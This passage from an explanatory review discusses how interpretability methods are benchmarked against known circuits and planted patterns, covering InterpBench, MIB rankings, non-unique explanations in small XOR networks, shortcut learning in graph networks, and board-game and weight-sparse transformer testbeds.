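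That conclusion would be premature, because with only ten methods the margin of error on the correlation is roughly 0.6 in either direction. One method, exact patching, also has a large influence on the correlation, which rises to 0.35 without it. Exact patching also did badly in Qwen, an ordinary language model, so its failure on the built model can't be due only to how that model was made. Across all ten methods, the built model's ranking agrees better with Qwen's (0.65) than GPT-2 Small's does (0.47).

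Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor results of exact patching to too few examples and to testing each edge separately. Testing edges separately can't explain why EAP did so much better on the built model, because EAP also tests them separately and is only an approximation of exact patching. Too few examples would add noise, but noise should pull an AUROC towards 0.5. Exact patching scored 0.28, which suggests that it tended to rank real edges below irrelevant ones. This could happen if, for example, many real edges worked against the right answer and so received negative scores.

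Mueller and colleagues ran seven of the ten methods on all four language models. The rankings of those seven methods are nearly the same across the language models, with correlations of at least 0.93 between every pair. The ranking on the built model correlates with theirs at only 0.47 to 0.67. So there seems to be a gap between the built model and the language models, although a smaller one than the figure of −0.03 implies.

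The gap could come from the measure rather than the model. MIB's CMD scores favour methods that find circuits using values from another input, but AUROC does not, which may be why EAP with average values does relatively well on the built model. The comparison also includes only one built model, so any quirk of its training affects the whole column. Scoring the built model's circuits by CMD as well would help to show whether the gap comes from the measure or the model.

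### Two measures on the same built models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on 16 models trained in the style of InterpBench. It measured both whether the methods found the known edges and whether the resulting circuits behaved like the full model.

The two measures sometimes produced opposite rankings. EAP was better than subnetwork probing on components at finding the known edges (average AUROC 0.90 compared with 0.82), but its circuits were worse at reproducing behaviour (CMD 0.17 compared with 0.14). Subnetwork probing on edges was almost as good as ACDC on CMD (0.047 and 0.043) but much worse on AUROC (0.85 and 0.96). Some of the AUROC gap may be an artefact of the small number of thresholds at which those two methods ran. Still, rankings can change a good deal between measures on the same models, so the mismatch in MIB is weak evidence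 that results on built models are misleading.

Tan and colleagues also show that a method with a good AUROC can find a poor circuit. Suppose a network has 100 edges, six of them in the circuit, and a method ranks six irrelevant edges first, then the six circuit edges, then the rest. Each circuit edge outranks 88 of the 94 irrelevant ones, so the AUROC is 0.94. But a researcher who kept the top six edges would have none of the circuit.

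The actual results were less extreme. When Tan and colleagues limited each circuit to the size of the known one, no method found more than 59% of the known edges in the median case. If failing on an easy case counts heavily against a method, this result arguably counts heavily against every method they tested. A more charitable explanation is that the known circuits are partly wrong, since some of the parts listed in InterpBench circuits seem to do nothing.

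Tan and colleagues' own method, Graph Circuit Learning, shows why success is also hard to interpret. It trains a neural network on 25 built models with known circuits, then uses the network to predict the circuits of new models. Its median AUROC on the 16 test models was 0.95. But the test models had the same kind of training as the 25, so the method may have learned what circuits look like after that training. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to built models and leave larger, ordinary ones to future work.

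### More than one correct explanation

A method can also fail on a built model by finding a different but equally valid explanation. The designers know that their algorithm describes the network, but they usually haven't shown that no other algorithm does.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria in mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

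Several algorithms compute XOR. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", then returns true if the first holds and the second doesn't. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then returns true if either holds. Both are correct, but they use different intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement.

They searched for explanations from two directions:

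1. *Circuit first.* They ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that made no mistakes. For each one, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, so that every gate's output followed correctly from its inputs.
2. *Algorithm first.* They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could stand for their variables. They kept the matches that passed every swap, meaning an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

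The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two algorithms, so by the field's standards the network was running both.

The larger number overstates the problem because the search didn't require circuits to be as small as possible. A working circuit with one useless connection added counts as a second circuit. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed the same kind of swap test that researchers use to confirm an explanation.

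When Méloux and colleagues then increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation in the second search, and none did in the first. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. These results are hard to extrapolate to a language model, which is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks.

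They also tried a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers were too large to search, but its last layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This shows that the problem isn't limited to logic gates. It is weaker evidence about larger networks, because the researchers gave the last layers only three neurons each to make the search possible.

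InterpBench's strictness loss should rule out many rival explanations, because an explanation that gives an important role to components outside the planted circuit would usually fail a swap. But the training doesn't rule out a different interpretation of the components inside the circuit, or a smaller circuit that omits some of them. Before marking a method wrong, benchmark organisers could test whether the circuit it found passes the same swaps as the planted one. If that circuit passes, the method has found another valid explanation, and its low score is weak evidence of how it would do on a language model.

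Researchers may not need a unique explanation of a network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motion in terms of different basic quantities and predict the same results. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. But two explanations that agree on every input tested so far could disagree on a new one, and then the choice between them would matter. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would settle which one to choose, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

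### Planted patterns that networks ignore

Another way to get an answer key is to plant a pattern in the training data and train a network as usual. Researchers have done this for years with graph neural networks, which classify graphs made of nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a typical test, half the graphs contain a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) and the other half a ring of five nodes. If a network learns to tell them apart, a good explanation method is supposed to highlight the house.

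In 2021, Lukas Faber and colleagues argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that judging methods against a ground truth can penalise good ones, because the network may have learned to use something else. They proposed three new benchmarks meant to avoid this problem.

In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of graph network on the house and ring data, and all three classified every graph correctly. They then used two explanation methods to score how important each node was to a network's answer, and compared these scores with the planted pattern. One of the methods matched the pattern perfectly for the GIN network, with an AUROC of 1.00, but the two methods scored only 0.78 and 0.77 for the GESN network.

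The usual conclusion would be that the methods work badly on GESN. But there is a second way to solve the task. A house has five nodes and six edges, while the ring has five of each. In a graph of 25 nodes, this one extra edge raises the average number of connections per node:

ring: 2 × 25 edges / 25 nodes = 2.00

house: 2 × 26 edges / 25 nodes = 2.08

A network can therefore get every answer right by measuring how connected the graph is, without recognising a house. Fontanesi and colleagues made a new answer key in which the important nodes were those with more than three connections. With this key, both methods scored 1.00 on GESN, while the method that had been perfect on GIN fell to 0.41. They found the same shortcut in three of the four datasets they examined.

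The new key fits very well, but Fontanesi and colleagues devised it after seeing the explanations. On this dataset, the third network's explanations also matched the new key better than the old one, although Fontanesi and colleagues believe this kind of network generally relies on the planted patterns. A more direct test would be to add one edge elsewhere in a graph with a ring, which raises the average to 2.08 without creating a house. A network that relies on the average should then change its answer.

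Even a network that relies on the house may not need all of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle alone leads to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. An explanation that highlights only the triangle might therefore be correct but score lower for omitting the other nodes. The paper proposes finding the smallest pattern that is enough for the correct prediction and scoring explanations against it. This would remove unnecessary parts, but the network doesn't always use a pattern just because it is sufficient.

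The problem doesn't affect every dataset. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared scores based on known patterns with scores based on the network's behaviour when parts of the graph are kept or removed. On three datasets, the two kinds of score ranked explanation methods in much the same order. This would make sense if those networks used the known patterns.

The lesson applies to language models whenever researchers know how the data were made but not what the network learned. Sheng and Fu knew the rules behind their logical proofs, but a transformer could have used a shortcut to choose the right next step. InterpBench guards against this by training networks on swaps of internal activations as well as on correct answers.

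### Testbeds between built and natural models

Several groups have tried to make testbeds more like language models while keeping some knowledge of the mechanisms inside. The testbeds differ in which parts of the mechanism are no longer known.

The smallest change is to put several known circuits into one model, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso did when they made circuits share an MLP. Gupta and colleagues also recommend this. It would make the models more like language models, which do many things at once, and let designers create many new models by combining existing programs. Gupta and colleagues also suggest assigning variables to directions within a component instead of to whole attention heads. Researchers would then know which directions store each variable, and could use the models to test SAEs and other featurizers.

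Such models may be hard to train. Tan and colleagues used InterpBench's procedure to train models on 30 more programs from TracrBench, and only eight passed their check. If the programs that fail tend to be the complicated ones, a benchmark made from the rest will be easier than it looks.

Transformers trained in the ordinary way on board games can still be checked against known facts. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that had learned to predict moves from records of chess and Othello games. The records determine which piece is on which square after every move, so the researchers had thousands of facts that a good dictionary of features might contain. They measured how well single SAE features detected these facts and how much of the board the features could reconstruct. The SAEs found many of the facts but did not perform as well as linear probes trained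 on the correct labels.

Researchers know the state of the Othello board, but not how the network represents it. Early linear probes read the board badly because researchers trained them to distinguish black pieces from white ones. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well when trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A benchmark that counted only features like "black piece on this square" as correct would have marked the network's actual features wrong. Knowing the board also doesn't reveal the circuit that keeps track of it or chooses a move.

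Weight-sparse transformers come closer to real language models because they learn from ordinary text or code. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned the model to a circuit small enough for people to read. In the circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark, one neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

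Nobody planted this circuit, so it is better evidence about what training produces than any of InterpBench's circuits. But because it wasn't known in advance, Gao and colleagues had to find it with a pruning method and confirm it by replacing activations. A benchmark based on it would therefore partly measure whether other methods agree with theirs. Ordinary transformers may also solve the same task differently, because they aren't constrained to use few connections.
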